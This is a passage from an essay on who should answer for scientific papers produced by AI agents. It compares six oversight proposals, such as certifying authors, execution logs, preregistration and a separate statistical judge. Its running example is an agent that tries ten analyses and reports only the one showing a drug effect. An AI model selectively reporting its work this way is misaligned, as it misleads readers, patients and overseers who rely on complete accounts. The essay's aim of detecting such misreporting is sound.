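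Excluding AI tools from authorship is a choice, like publishers' earlier decision that someone who only raised the money for a study is not an author, even though the study could not have happened without her. COPE's argument that AI tools are not legal entities rests on current law, which a legislature could change. The choice also affects who gets credit, because if a researcher types a topic and an agent does the rest, listing her as the only author credits her with work she did not do.

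But a political choice can be a good one, because if the agent were the drug paper's only author, a reader who suspected that some analyses were missing would have nobody to write to. Publishers could meet both concerns by recording who did the work separately from who answers for it. OpenAI did roughly this in August 2026, when it said that people had not come up with its ten proofs but that they took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

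### Six proposals and the best-of-ten error

The drug study is a useful test of proposals for making someone answerable, because every sentence in the paper could be accurate. A good proposal would reveal the missing analyses or stop the false result. It would also name someone who could have prevented the error, not just someone to blame afterwards.

| Proposal | Would it expose the error? | Would it name someone who could have prevented it? |
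|---|---|---|
| Certifying author | Only if she has to read the log | Yes, if she can refuse to sign |
| Senior author | Only if he asks about other analyses | Yes, though he may not think to ask |
| Mandatory logs and code | Yes, if they are complete and someone reads them | No |
| Preregistration | Yes, if the agent has not seen the data and someone compares the plan with the paper | Yes, the person who registered the plan |
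| Responsibility map | Not by itself | Yes, if people's duties match their powers |
| Separate judge | It would usually stop the false result | Yes, the judge |

### The certifying author

The philosopher Brian Earp has proposed that a certifying author vouch for an AI-produced paper. The role is similar to that of company auditors, who sign accounts that other people prepared and can lose their licence or be sued if they were careless.

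The role would remove one temptation to mislead, because a researcher could take responsibility for an agent's paper without pretending that the ideas were hers. David Resnik objects that no one can answer for what they do not understand. This is a serious problem if an agent uses methods that the certifier has never studied. If a reader asked a question, she could repeat what the agent wrote but could not judge whether it was true.

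However, a certifier could vouch for less than the whole paper. She might state that she had read the log, rerun the code and confirmed that the paper mentions every analysis. She would still need to know enough statistics to recognise that running ten analyses is a problem.

The proposal therefore depends on what the certificate covers. If the certifier read only the drug paper, she would miss the error, and the patient would only have someone to blame. If she had to read the log, she would probably see the other nine analyses and could refuse to sign. She would also need time and some reward for the work. If the laboratory paid her for each paper she approved, she would have a reason to read quickly.

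### The senior author

Some people may think a new role is unnecessary, because professors already sign papers based on experiments they did not do. Frances Arnold, for example, answered for a paper whose problems were in a colleague's notebook. They might compare a scientist who supervises an agent to the head of a laboratory who supervises a student.

The analogy with a professor and her student supports the view that someone can answer for work she did not carry out. It gives less reason to expect that she will find mistakes. A student would probably mention nine failed analyses, but an agent may not. The professor has also had years to learn when to double-check the student's work, whereas the model behind an agent may have changed since last month, so what its supervisor has learned about checking it may no longer apply.

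Under the ICMJE criteria, general supervision alone does not make someone an author. The supervisor of the drug study could prevent the error by asking how many analyses the agent had tried. A journal could make him more likely to ask by putting the question on its submission form and requiring a number.

### Mandatory logs and code

Journals could require authors to submit the agent's execution log and code with the paper. Luo and colleagues' experiments support this, since an AI reviewer spotted selective reporting more accurately when it could see the log and code. A human referee who opened the drug study's log might find the nine analyses in an afternoon.

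A complete log may still not be enough. Suppose a researcher starts the agent ten times and tells it to do one analysis each time. She then submits the paper from the only run that found an effect, along with its log. The log is accurate, but it leaves out the other nine runs. To prevent this, someone other than the researcher has to record every run. The company that provides the agent could do so, because it already counts runs to bill its customers.

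Logs can also contain patients' records or commercial secrets, so some authors could share them only in confidence. They are also long, and Kirgis and colleagues spent more than a hundred hours on the logs of a few runs, which no unpaid referee would do. A journal could start by printing the number of runs and analyses from the log in every paper. A reader who saw that the drug result was one of ten would know to demand stronger evidence.

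None of this makes anyone responsible for reading the log. The requirement would let anyone who did read it see the error, and would make it harder for the authors to claim that they could not have known.

### Preregistration for agents

Researchers who preregister a study record their hypothesis and planned analysis, with a date, before they see the data. Since 2005, ICMJE's member medical journals have required a similar step for clinical trials, which must be on a public register before they enrol patients.

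Registration seems to have changed what trials report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded US trials of treatments to prevent or treat heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but we would expect a drop if researchers could no longer choose their best result.

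An agent could register a plan in seconds, and the system that Explore Science built to run psychology studies recorded its predictions before it had any data. The drug study is a harder case because the hospital records already existed, so the agent could have tried ten analyses and then registered the one that worked. The hospital could prevent this by releasing the records only after the researcher had registered a plan. The agent might also register ten plans and mention only one, so the register would have to show them all.

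Someone must also compare the plan with the paper. Ben Goldacre and his colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had not reported their planned outcomes properly. They wrote to the journals about each of the 58, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. Software could now do much of this comparison before publication, but an editor would still have to act on the results.

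Preregistration suits a study with one clear question, but it fits exploratory work poorly because the point of such work is to look at the data in many ways. Authors can still publish exploratory work if they label it as exploratory and test the best idea on new data.

### A responsibility map

Before using an agent, a laboratory could also decide who will answer for each part of the work. For the drug study, the laboratory might make the agent's maker responsible for reporting the number of analyses, the researcher for specifying the main analysis in advance, and the university for storing the logs. The head of the laboratory would confirm that each had done their part before submitting the paper.

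This would address the diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes someone else has checked. A list of contributions, by contrast, appears only after the work is over. The map would make someone responsible for finding the missing analyses, though it would not expose them by itself.

The map could be unfair if the people with the most power write it. A professor could give every duty to a postdoctoral researcher on a one-year contract, and the maker could refuse to accept any. A fair map would give someone a duty only if she has the records, the time and the authority to stop the paper. The maker's duties would also have to be in its contract, because a laboratory's internal document does not bind an outside company.

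### Separating the work from the verdict

The agent in the drug study ran the analyses, judged them and decided what to report. A laboratory could give the last two jobs to someone else. For example, a statistician could set aside half of the hospital records before the agent starts. The agent could analyse the other half in any number of ways, but would then have to submit one result for her to test on the half it has not seen.

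If the drug has no effect, her test cuts the chance of a false finding from about 40% to about 2%, just as repeating a winning run on new data would. She would not need to read the log or know how many analyses the agent tried.

Splitting the data makes real effects easier to miss. If a test on all the records would detect a real effect 80% of the time, the same test on half of them would detect it only about 51% of the time. A laboratory with plenty of records could tolerate this loss, but one studying a rare disease might not. The statistician must also allow only one attempt, because if the agent can keep submitting results until one passes, the best-of-ten error will recur in her half of the data.

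Another AI system could act as the judge, but if it used the same model, it might miss the same errors as the agent. Even a human judge with new records would repeat some errors. If the hospital had recorded memory loss wrongly for patients on the drug, both halves of the data would be wrong in the same way. Someone would have to collect new data at another hospital to discover the error.

The statistician would be easy to identify and could have prevented the error. She should not be an author of the paper or depend on the head of the laboratory for her next contract. She also needs the power to stop publication, which the reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations did not have.
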